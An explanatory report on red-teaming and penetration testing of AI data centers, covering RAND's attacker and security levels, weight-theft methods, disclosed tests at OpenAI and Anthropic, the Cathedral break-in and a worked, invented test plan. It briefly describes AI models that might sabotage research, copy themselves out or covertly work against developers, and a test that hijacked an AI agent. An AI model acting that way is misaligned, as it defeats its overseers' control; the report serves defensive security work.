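# Penetration testing and red-teaming of AI data centers, physical and cyber

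## What is being tested, and against which attackers?

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out whether the defenses hold. In a red-team test, the testers also imitate a particular enemy and go after what that enemy would want, usually without the defending staff knowing. Companies and governments have tested their computer networks in these ways for decades. A newer target is the AI data center, a building or campus of AI chips with the power, cooling, networks and staff needed to run them. Companies use these data centers to train AI models and serve those models to customers.

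A thief mostly wants information from such a site. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned during training, and whoever copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, an expense that someone with stolen weights avoids. To run the model, the thief also needs its architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and enough computing power, whose cost RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word).

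### Inside the site, and around it

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered SP 800-239, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone holds the AI chips. Fast links join the chips within and across racks, so that tens of thousands can work as one machine. While a model trains or answers questions, its weights sit in memory packaged with the chips. The storage zone keeps the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of a half-finished model that a training run saves so that it can restart after a failure.

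Users and administrators enter through the access zone, which checks their identities. Outside data also enters there. A gateway in this zone passes each customer's request to a server running the right model. Administrators use the management zone to configure the other three zones, schedule jobs, issue accounts and watch the logs. The management zone also connects to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small separate computers on the server boards that let an administrator restart a machine or replace its firmware remotely. Firmware runs beneath the operating system, so an intruder who reaches it can keep access even after the server's software is completely reinstalled.

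Guo and Tomlinson's draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain, the staff and the operational technology (OT), meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as power and cooling, to a parallel effort. Yet its list of threats includes disloyal employees, tampered hardware and attacks on cooling. A company that limits a test to the draft's four zones will leave out the gate, the loading dock and the chillers. It will also miss some routes to the computers themselves, since a technician with a badge can reach a server without passing through the access zone. Guo and Tomlinson found no established standards or best practices specific to the security of AI data centers, so the company has no accepted checklist to use instead.

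### What an attacker may want

An attacker may want to copy something, alter something or stop the site from operating. These attacks threaten what security specialists call confidentiality, integrity and availability, respectively.

Attackers may try to copy a model's weights or the research behind it. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so defenders can watch for a transfer of that size or slow it down. Research is much smaller. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that some of the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. So even if a red team fails to get a terabyte out of the storage zone, a rival could still learn how the company trains its models.

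Attackers can also alter a model, which is harder to notice. They can poison training data so that the model learns something its makers did not intend, or tamper with the weights directly. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that the incentive to sabotage will rise steeply if rival countries are level when AI models start to do much of AI research. Progress could then be so fast that a country set back by sabotage might never catch up. Damage that builds up slowly could waste months of work before anyone noticed it.

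An attacker can stop a site by flooding its models with computation-heavy requests or by attacking its power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson note that at this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that a single failed machine can halt a weeks-long training run. Operators are used to breakdowns, which probably gives a patient saboteur some cover.

### Five grades of attacker, five grades of defense

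RAND grades attacks by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, and defenses by "security level", from SL1 to SL5. Each security level is meant to defend against attacks of the same number. An attack's grade describes the operation, not the organization behind it. A leading cyber power, for example, can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but saves OC5 effort for a handful of top priorities. The example attacks below come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which models nine scenarios on the same scale.

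| Level | People, time and budget | Example of an attack | One measure at the matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Phishing emails | Login with more than a password |
| OC2 / SL2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Theft of a company's data | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| OC3 / SL3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means and real access | Ransomware | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
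| OC4 / SL4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, one year, up to $10 million, with state support | Attack on large infrastructure | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave the weight store |
| OC5 / SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state access built over decades | Espionage | Weights on a network with no outside connection, except in production use |

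The attacker levels are not evenly spaced. From OC4 to OC5, the staff grows tenfold, the budget grows a hundredfold, and the work lasts several years instead of one. A company can hire the equivalent of OC3, which is ten experienced professionals for several months, but not the equivalent of OC5, and no test design can fully make up for the difference.

RAND also words its claim for SL5 more cautiously than those for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers or most of them, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

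In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach. By August 2026 it had changed its view for one kind of site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that builders could construct now with proven technologies. The facility would only run finished models, on fixed software, with few connections and tight limits on who may enter, so the design is not meant for a site where researchers train new models. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and working toward SL3, but that was one well-placed person's impression and is now a year and a half old.

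Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, uses RAND's most capable attacker, a group of about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's 2024 levels cover only theft of weights, but the Task Force also aims to protect integrity and availability. The draft counts AI models among the possible insiders, since a model that does not share its makers' aims might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the building, although version 0.1 has no measures specific to that danger.

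A security level such as "SL4" should be quoted with the asset and the threat it covers, because it is hard to interpret alone. A site could merit SL4 for protecting model weights and still have almost no defense against an attacker who shuts off the cooling. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a separate set of levels for research insights, and they expect that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

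### Thirty-eight ways in

RAND lists 38 methods for stealing weights, in nine groups. Fifteen are familiar digital break-ins. Of these, four involve running unauthorized code, including code that exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them), and four abuse existing credentials. Four more undermine the access control system itself, and three bypass it, for instance by finding a less guarded second copy of the data.

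Five more methods are specific to AI, such as querying a model enough times to build an imitation from its answers. RAND groups three others together: wiretaps, entry into networks with no outside connection, and side channels (information leaked by a machine's timing, power use or emissions). Three methods go through the supply chain. Five are human intelligence methods, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Physical access is the largest group, with seven methods ranging from slipping past door controls to armed break-in and military takeover.

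A test confined to the network leaves out at least the physical and human methods, which make up nearly a third of RAND's list of attack methods. Methods from different groups are often independent ways to reach the same model weights, according to RAND, so strength in one area often doesn't make up for weakness in another. Some of the physical methods are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

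RAND also had its experts score each method from 1 to 5 for feasibility at each grade of attacker. Eight methods got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5, so a company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. The scores apply to an average technology company with SL1 defenses, not a guarded campus, and an attack counts as a success even if it is only one step toward the weights. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers. They agreed much less about physical, human and supply-chain methods and about what states can do, which are the questions the owner of an AI data center would most want answered.

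### Audits, scans, tests and exercises

Owners check their defenses in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse because people call nearly all of these checks "tests." As a running example, suppose a site's rules require its BMCs to sit on a separate network that ordinary office computers can't reach.

An audit checks whether the site has the controls that a rule or contract requires. The auditor compares those requirements with the network diagram and the settings, and records whether they agree. Guo and Tomlinson describe conventional audits as snapshots, which suit a site poorly if its models and data change constantly.

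A vulnerability scan is narrower and looks only for known flaws. For example, software checks the controllers and lists those with outdated firmware. The British Government Security Group's guidance, *Discovering vulnerabilities*, recommends scanning at regular intervals because it is cheap and automatic. A scan does not exploit the flaws it finds, and *Test and verify security*, from Digital NSW in the Australian state of New South Wales, sets the same limit for vulnerability assessments.

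In a penetration test, someone tries to exploit a weakness to find out whether a skilled person can get through. Here the tester would start from an office computer and try to reach the controllers. NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* collects several definitions, most of which describe assessors who work under set constraints and try to defeat a system's security features. According to one, testers usually look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *CHECK penetration testing*, treats the exercise as a way of gaining assurance, though that assurance covers only the agreed scope.

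A red-team test starts from the attacker's goal. It checks whether a particular attacker could get the model weights and whether the staff would notice in time to prevent it. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organization's missions or business processes. A NIST control reproduced on the website ATO Pathways allows for social engineering by email, telephone and personal conversation alongside technical attacks. The team will take the easiest route to its goal. If borrowing a cleaner's badge is easier than breaking into the controllers' network, the team will borrow the badge, and the owner will learn nothing about the controllers. A red-team report is therefore a poor substitute for a list of flaws. A clean scan, likewise, gives little evidence that the guards are alert.

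The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), written for tests of financial firms, describes purple-teaming as a collaboration between the red team, who act as the attackers, and the blue team, the staff who detect and respond to attacks. The teams use it to find out why the defenders missed something and whether they can catch it now. For example, the red team can repeat its crossing into the controllers' network while the blue team watches for the alert that should have sounded the first time.

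In a tabletop exercise, managers talk through a hypothetical attack. For example, they might hear that someone may have taken over the controllers in half the cluster. The exercise tests whether they know who has the authority to stop a training run that has been going for a month, and whether anyone can reach that person at three in the morning.

RAND's higher security levels call for more testing. SL1 includes internal security reviews, and SL2 adds mandatory external ones. SL3 adds continuous penetration testing, tests of physical access, and an elite, well-funded external red team that has access to the design and code and also simulates a disloyal employee. SL4 adds testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, who try to steal the model weights by both automated and manual means. At SL5, the company searches for zero-day vulnerabilities in its own critical systems.

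### Red-teaming a model is a different job

In the AI industry, "red-teaming" more often means prompting a model to see whether it will misbehave, for example by giving instructions for a weapon. These tests don't measure how well the servers that store the model's weights are secured.

AI red-teaming and cyber red-teaming have developed separately. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. The teams attacked an AI component in all of the AI papers and none of the cyber papers. The AI papers did not report the preparatory stages that are routine in security work, such as agreeing terms beforehand and scanning for weaknesses. Sinha and colleagues argue that the two fields should merge because attackers target the weakest link, whether or not it involves AI. Opponents reply that AI systems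 are fundamentally different from ordinary software, and that imposing cybersecurity practices on AI red-teaming would hold back the newer field while it is changing fast.

For data centers, the case for merging is strong at the gateway in the access zone, which takes in text from strangers all day. RAND's list includes prompts that cause a system to run an attacker's code, so a red team that wants the weights may well begin with a prompt. The team would judge that prompt by what it lets them reach inside the site, rather than by how well the model behaves.

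### What "the most sophisticated known attacks" can mean

A contract or regulation may require testers to use the most sophisticated attacks known. That requirement is imprecise, because people know of attacks in different ways.

Some techniques have been used in real attacks. RAND cites the Triangulation attack, which put spyware on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky, and Guo and Tomlinson cite a malicious package that attackers slipped into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used AI software library, in December 2022. Investigators have analyzed such cases in detail, so a red team can imitate them fairly closely. But real attacks are often less sophisticated, and a test limited to exotic methods could miss them. The breach of the password manager LastPass, for example, began with a flaw on an employee's home computer for which a fix had existed for more than two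 years.

Other techniques come from researchers. Guo and Tomlinson point to work showing that a known way of corrupting computer memory also works on AI chips and can badly reduce a model's accuracy. Such work shows that an attack is possible under the researchers' conditions, but finding out whether it works on a particular cluster takes testers who know chips and firmware.

Outsiders can only infer some attacker capabilities. RAND listed a method if there was public evidence of its real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened in cases not open to the public. Many of the national security specialists among these experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A catalog of published attacks must therefore understate what an OC5 operation can do, and nobody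 outside the agencies can measure by how much. Testers can't replay a technique they have never seen, but they can assume it worked, start the red team inside the network with the access it would have given, and see how the remaining defenses respond.

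## Has anyone publicly tested an AI data center this way?

There appears to be no published report of a red team attacking a working AI data center, either over the network or in person. The closest thing is an account of a guided visit in which former special forces operators explained how they would attack the site. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed tests of their networks, products and models, but haven't described any of these as a test of a building.

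Such tests may well happen in private. Owners have good reason to keep reports of exploitable flaws secret, because attackers could use them until the owners fix the flaws. RAND's SL3 already calls for an elite external red team, and a company that hires one doesn't have to announce it.

### A guided visit in November 2024

Jeremie and Edouard Harris work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked what the United States would need in order to build and protect an AI much more capable than people at every task. They spent 12 months on the question and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and executives of companies that build data centers.

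In November 2024, Harris and Harris joined a team of former special forces operators and intelligence professionals who visited a data center to assess its security. They blacked out part of their description of the site but disclosed that it contained the AI clusters of a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run data centers on the largest scale. The number of sites they visited is unclear, because their introduction mentions visits to "data centers" but their detailed account covers one.

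TIME journalist Billy Perrigo wrote in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that a top US technology company operated the site. The Harris brothers' own wording could also describe a building run by a colocation firm, which rents out space and power for other companies' computers. The difference matters because the brothers found that security practices vary widely between the two kinds of operator.

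On the tour, the operators asked unexpected questions, such as who had made the fire alarms and which construction company had built the place. They looked at the equipment and judged what it would take to disable it. This was an expert assessment rather than a penetration test or a red-team test. Harris and Harris describe no attempt to disable anything, get past a guard or break into a computer. The visitors had permission to be there, so the visit didn't test whether the staff would have stopped them without it.

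Their main finding concerns sabotage. One operator estimated that a strike on a key component would cost less than $20,000. Someone then asked the site's head of security how long repairs would take, and he or she answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris concluded that an attacker could spend $20,000 to $30,000 and shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months. They added that every widely cited assessment they knew of had overlooked this threat. RAND's 2024 security levels do not address it, because they cover only the theft of weights.

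The repair time in that estimate is better supported than the cost. It came from the person responsible for the site's security, and Harris and Harris also report that many critical components are on back-order for years. The cost came from someone who had run such operations elsewhere, and it assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts. It is the cost of a successful strike and doesn't indicate how likely a strike is to succeed. One of the former special forces operators also said that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the least expensive versions of the attack. There is no public information on whether the owner has since installed them.

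Harris and Harris found security at these sites uneven. For example, a visitor would struggle to photograph the server rooms but could easily do something else that they redacted. They blame the lack of a common standard. Data center operators mostly follow the security terms in their customers' contracts, so security at each site depends on some company's tolerance for risk.

### Claims of theft, and what nobody outside can check

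The brothers based their conclusions about theft much more on interviews than on the visit. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab. During an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that their employer was China's leading AI lab, because China was probably spying on all the work done there.

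Some of the supporting evidence is public. Harris and Harris point to a phishing campaign against OpenAI's staff, a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. These cases show that spies and thieves are interested and sometimes succeed. None of them involved stealing model weights from a data center, so "almost certainly" is a judgment about how the attackers compare with the defenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly told Perrigo that criminal gangs had already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

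A former OpenAI researcher also told the brothers about two vulnerabilities that would let a state steal weights. According to Perrigo, someone had reported one of them on the company's internal Slack, and nobody dealt with it for months. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated. The details are blacked out, so readers can't tell which side is right.

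Perrigo also reports two incidents that the brothers heard about from security officials and data center operators. In one, attackers stole intellectual property from a top US company's AI data center. In the other, someone attacked a specific component at a similar site, and the attack would have shut the site down for months if it had worked. The second story would be better evidence than any estimate made on a tour, because a real attacker chose the target. But neither story includes a company name, a date or a supporting document.

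The authors replaced each blacked-out passage with one of random length, so that nobody could guess the words from the length of the gap. They say people involved asked them not to disclose the components or techniques. They also told Perrigo that a full version had circulated in the White House. Withholding a cheap method of sabotage is clearly right while sites remain exposed to it, but it means outsiders can't check whether the method would work, whether the site was typical or whether anyone has fixed the weakness. The visit is good evidence that experienced people think physical sabotage is neglected, but much weaker evidence for the claim in Perrigo's headline, which covers every AI data center.

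Supply chains were another worry, which a tour could hardly examine. China makes many of the electrical and cooling parts that data centers depend on. A former intelligence official told the brothers that the only guaranteed defense was to control every component from mining to installation. Harris and Harris accept that perfect security is impossible. They would settle for sites where investigators could trace an attack to the country behind it, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

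They also argue that new projects should bring in people with experience of state sabotage at the design stage, for red-teaming, penetration tests and tabletop exercises. Builders could start with one AI chip, or a group of eight on a simulated network, let testers attack it, and fix what they find before building at full scale. That would be a cheap way to find flaws in the computing equipment, but it would not test a data center's perimeter, cooling system or overnight staffing.

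### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) is the clearest statement by an AI company about hiring outside attackers. The company had hired SpecterOps, a security firm, to continuously simulate attacks on its infrastructure. OpenAI has since described a government test of one product (*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025) and a large internal search for flaws (*The defender’s window is closing*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also announces outside testing, but of models.

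| Company | Tester | Scope | Attacker imitated | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SpecterOps | "Corporate, cloud and production environments" | Not specified beyond "sophisticated threats" | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI | CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The ChatGPT Agent product | A sophisticated attacker trying to take over a user's session | Two flaws, and the success rate of the attack |
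| OpenAI | Its own staff and AI agents | More than 100 service areas | Attackers with capable AI agents | Figures on how the company handled its findings |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business | Models and their safeguards | Not specified | None in the announcement |

The table covers only these two companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and the cloud and colocation firms may have disclosed tests of their own.

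"Production" normally means the live systems that serve customers, so SpecterOps may have attacked some of the machines that run OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not say whether the training clusters were in scope, what the testers were trying to reach or how far they got. In the same announcement, it described access controls, security monitoring and other protections planned for new sites such as Stargate, its large data center project, but did not mention any test of them.

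SpecterOps (2026) confirms the relationship, listing OpenAI among the organizations whose red teams and defenders it has worked with. OpenAI also chose SpecterOps for the first group of security firms and businesses to get access to its advanced hacking models, and the two have worked together on material for training OpenAI's models. These ties don't show that SpecterOps went easy on its client, but anyone relying on the tests as independent evidence should know about them.

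CAISI's test shows how much a company can reveal safely. In July 2025 its specialists attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf, and found two previously unknown flaws. They first thought neither was exploitable, but then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the full attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI disclosed the tester, the target, the consequences and the success rate. Outsiders would learn much more than they know now from a similar summary of SpecterOps's work, and it would not help a thief.

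The internal hunt, which OpenAI described in September 2026, was much larger. More than 250 people used the company's latest hacking models to find flaws and write fixes, closing 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Agents tried to reproduce suspected flaws in isolated copies of the software and succeeded with 19.5% of them. After this step, only 0.81% of findings were false alarms.

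These figures show that OpenAI can sort real flaws from noise, which is useful when agents produce so many reports. They don't show whether an attacker could have reached the model weights before the hunt, or could now. OpenAI also didn't give the total number of flaws, so readers can't tell whether 53 was most of the serious ones or a small fraction. The percentages are less informative than OpenAI's admission that follow-up checks found a gap between the patches engineers had approved and the fixes actually running on its machines.

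Both companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. In 2025 OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. That is a tenth of the maximum budget for an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, so a bounty might pay for a skilled individual's time but not for a team of ten working for months. The best-known break-in at an AI company by people who meant to report it came through a bounty program, but a well-funded company carried it out.

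### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a security startup, a few months before the break-in. Investors value it at $1.4 billion, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post story on the case. In early October 2026, Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered the company's internal systems.

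TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried to break in for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. The 12 hours in the headlines don't include the earlier days of failed attempts. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer data, and Slack messages.

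The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary office software can compromise even the most advanced organizations. It stressed that some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic replied that the agents had reached a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said the agents had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the danger to national security.

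They also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Anthropic says that Cathedral broke the terms of the bounty program by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both had money at stake, since Cathedral sells security services and has contracts with three federal agencies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

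Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI startup Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought they exposed a gap in how Anthropic deals with outside software suppliers, but he also described connecting outside applications to company systems as an acute problem for the whole industry. That seems a fair reading. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that research secrets can leak through a short conversation, so Anthropic's claim that the weights were safe doesn't fully resolve the concern about Slack. Whether these messages held any is not public.

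We still learn almost nothing about Anthropic's data centers from the case. Cathedral went through office software, and neither side has described an attempt to enter a building, a cluster or the systems that store the weights. The agents might have failed to reach the weights, or Cathedral might never have told them to try, so we can't count this as a successful defense. A planned red-team test would have named the weights as the goal and recorded which of these happened. It would also have had a control group inside Anthropic to watch the attack and settle disputes about the rules during the test.

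Cathedral did test whether the defenders would notice an intruder, as a red team would. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off access the same day. Other activity may have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic kept the affected services offline until the suppliers confirmed their repairs.

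### May the embedded assessors look at security?

By then both companies had promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. These evaluators could in principle fill some of the gap, because they see documents that the public doesn't. But most of their announced work is about how AI models behave.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

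Access that broad might let METR read about security controls and past tests, but that is closer to an audit than to an attack, and it is unclear whether METR's remit covers data center security. Anthropic's other two evaluators have narrower jobs. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. The work Anthropic has announced for Accenture is evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and testing their safeguards.

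OpenAI's program is easier to judge, because the company has set out a scope for each of its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes them:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of models during training.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, and will also assess the company's monitoring of its models.
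- Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

None of these assignments includes testing networks or buildings against outside attackers. Apollo's comes closest, because a model that secretly works against its makers is a kind of insider, as the SL5 Task Force recognizes in its draft standard. A finding that OpenAI would catch such a model might help in judging its internal monitoring, but it would not show whether a technician with a stolen badge could reach the servers.

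The assessors may also have trouble learning about security by accident. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

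The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further condition that bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an engineer mentioned that a serious flaw had gone unfixed for months, Apollo could not report it on the engineer's word alone. It could still disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions.

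Some of these restrictions make sense for security reasons. Every outsider with an account and a company laptop is another person a spy can bribe or impersonate, and the Slack messages that Cathedral reached show why a company might hesitate to open its own to outsiders. Assessors could still learn a good deal without such access. For example, OpenAI could show an assessor SpecterOps's reports and let the assessor publish whether the tests covered the training clusters, whether anyone tried to enter a building, and whether the staff noticed.

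## How is a full red-team test set up and run?

The most detailed public rules for red-team tests are those for banks, and an AI company planning a test can borrow from them. The Bank of England has run its testing program, CBEST, since 2014. It can order a test during routine supervision or after an incident, according to its *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank maintains a common method for authorities elsewhere in Europe, currently set out in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025).

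Authorities adopt TIBER-EU voluntarily, but the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes red-team tests compulsory for important financial firms. Those firms must be tested at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the binding details and follows TIBER-EU closely. American regulators have concentrated on tabletop exercises instead, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*.

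These exercises are red-team tests, although DORA and CBEST both use the term "penetration test". The testers imitate particular attackers, and the defenders don't know a test is coming.

Suppose an AI company wants to test a 100-megawatt site where it trains its largest models on 50,000 chips. The site, plan and results described here are invented. The company gives the test a code name, Larch, as banks do, so that anyone who finds a stray document won't learn whose weaknesses it describes.

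| Phase | CBEST, typical | TIBER-EU and DORA | Larch (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 6 weeks | Up to 6 months | Weeks 1–12 |
| Threat intelligence | About 10 weeks | About 4 to 6 weeks | Weeks 13–18 |
| Attack plan | About 14 weeks for plan, attack and review | About 2 to 3 weeks | Weeks 19–21 |
| Attack | Part of the same 14 weeks | At least 12 weeks | Weeks 22–35 |
| Reports, replay and purple-teaming | Part of the same 14 weeks | Up to 10 weeks | Weeks 36–45 |
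| Summary and repair plan | About 4 weeks | Up to 8 weeks after the authority has checked the reports | Weeks 46–53 |

The CBEST figures add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, an average test takes 9 to 12 months. Hiring probably explains some of the difference, since the length of the first phase depends mainly on how quickly a bank can sign up its testers. Under TIBER-EU, a bank that used all the time allowed for preparation and closing would need at least 62 weeks, even with the shortest permitted attack. An AI company may replace much of its software in that time, so Larch's owner should start repairs as soon as the testers find something serious.

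### The few who know

A small control group inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone else. The European Commission wants secrecy because security staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which changes the result. It also wants the group to be as small as possible. The Bank of England usually allows one expert for each system under test, along with people with the authority to make decisions about risk.

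The control group should include some of the people at the top of the incident-reporting chain. If an analyst catches the testers, the report will reach someone who knows about the test and can stop the report from going further, for instance to the police. The control group also needs to hear about every detection to tell whether the defenders are responding to the testers or to a real intruder.

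Financial authorities also oversee tests of banks. Under TIBER-EU and DORA, the authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow every phase. The ECB lets the manager refuse to recognize a test if there are strong signs of misconduct. In Britain, testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff about the test or pressed for a flattering report.

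An AI company that commissions its own test has nobody in this role unless it appoints someone. Larch's owner hires a former bank test manager and agrees that she may tell outsiders whether the company kept to the plan. The control group has six members: an executive who leads it, the heads of cluster operations, facilities and incident response, the supervisor of the guards, and a lawyer. The guards' supervisor is included because Larch's testers will try to enter the building, and someone must be able to call the guards off. A bank might manage without this member.

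### Three objectives, and what would prove them

Preparation for a bank's test starts with its critical functions, such as making payments. The control group lists the computer systems behind each function and sets "flags", the targets the testers must try to reach. The ECB considers ten functions enough for one test. The bank has to explain why it left out any critical function, and its board approves the final list. In CBEST, the regulator picks the services and the bank proposes the systems, which gives the bank less room to leave out a service that might embarrass it.

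The testers can enter through any part of the bank's own IT, including systems without a flag. Outside suppliers are harder to include, and the ECB recommends that banks write permission for testing into their service contracts. For an AI site, these would include contracts with the guard company, the firm that maintains the chillers and perhaps a landlord.

DORA also requires the threat-intelligence firm to describe at least one attack each on confidentiality, integrity and availability. At Larch, these are copying a model's weights, altering a training run and shutting down the site.

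| Objective | What the testers try to do | Evidence of success | Where they must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | Get a two-terabyte dummy file out of the weight store | The whole file arrives, intact, on an outside server that the control group owns | They never copy real weights |
| Alter a training run | Add a harmless marked record to a test dataset with the same protections as the real one | The marker appears in the log of a small training job, and nobody approved the change | They never change real data, code or checkpoints |
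| Stop the site | Reach a position from which they could shut off cooling to one hall | They photograph a numbered tag hidden there or log in with control rights, and the head of facilities confirms that a shutdown was possible | They send no commands and touch no equipment |

For each objective, the testers and defenders also record when anyone first noticed the intrusion. An intruder caught in ten minutes is a different problem from one who stays for a month, even if both reach the same server.

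The control group decides beforehand what evidence will count as success, because people argue about it afterward. No one defined success in advance for Cathedral and Anthropic, and they still disagree about how serious Cathedral's break-in was. Larch's testers can't claim to have stolen the weights if they only saw a list of file names, and the company can't dismiss a complete copy of the dummy file as theoretical.

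The dummy file must also be as hard to steal as the real weights. If the company leaves it unencrypted, or puts it on a less guarded server, the test will exaggerate the danger.

The size of the weight file affects the test schedule. Suppose the site limits traffic out of the weight store to one megabyte per second, a measure of the kind RAND recommends at SL4. Copying out a two-terabyte file would then take 23 days. In a 14-week attack, the testers would have to reach the store by about the tenth week to finish, and the defenders would have more than three weeks to notice the transfer.

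### Studying the target as an attacker would

Before the testers attack a bank, a threat-intelligence firm works out which real attackers might target it and what they could learn about it. The firm's report covers leaked passwords, web addresses that people could mistake for the bank's own, revealing posts by employees and information for sale on criminal markets. Where relevant, it also covers ways into the buildings. The firm must be from outside the bank. If it belongs to the same company as the testers, separate staff must do the two jobs.

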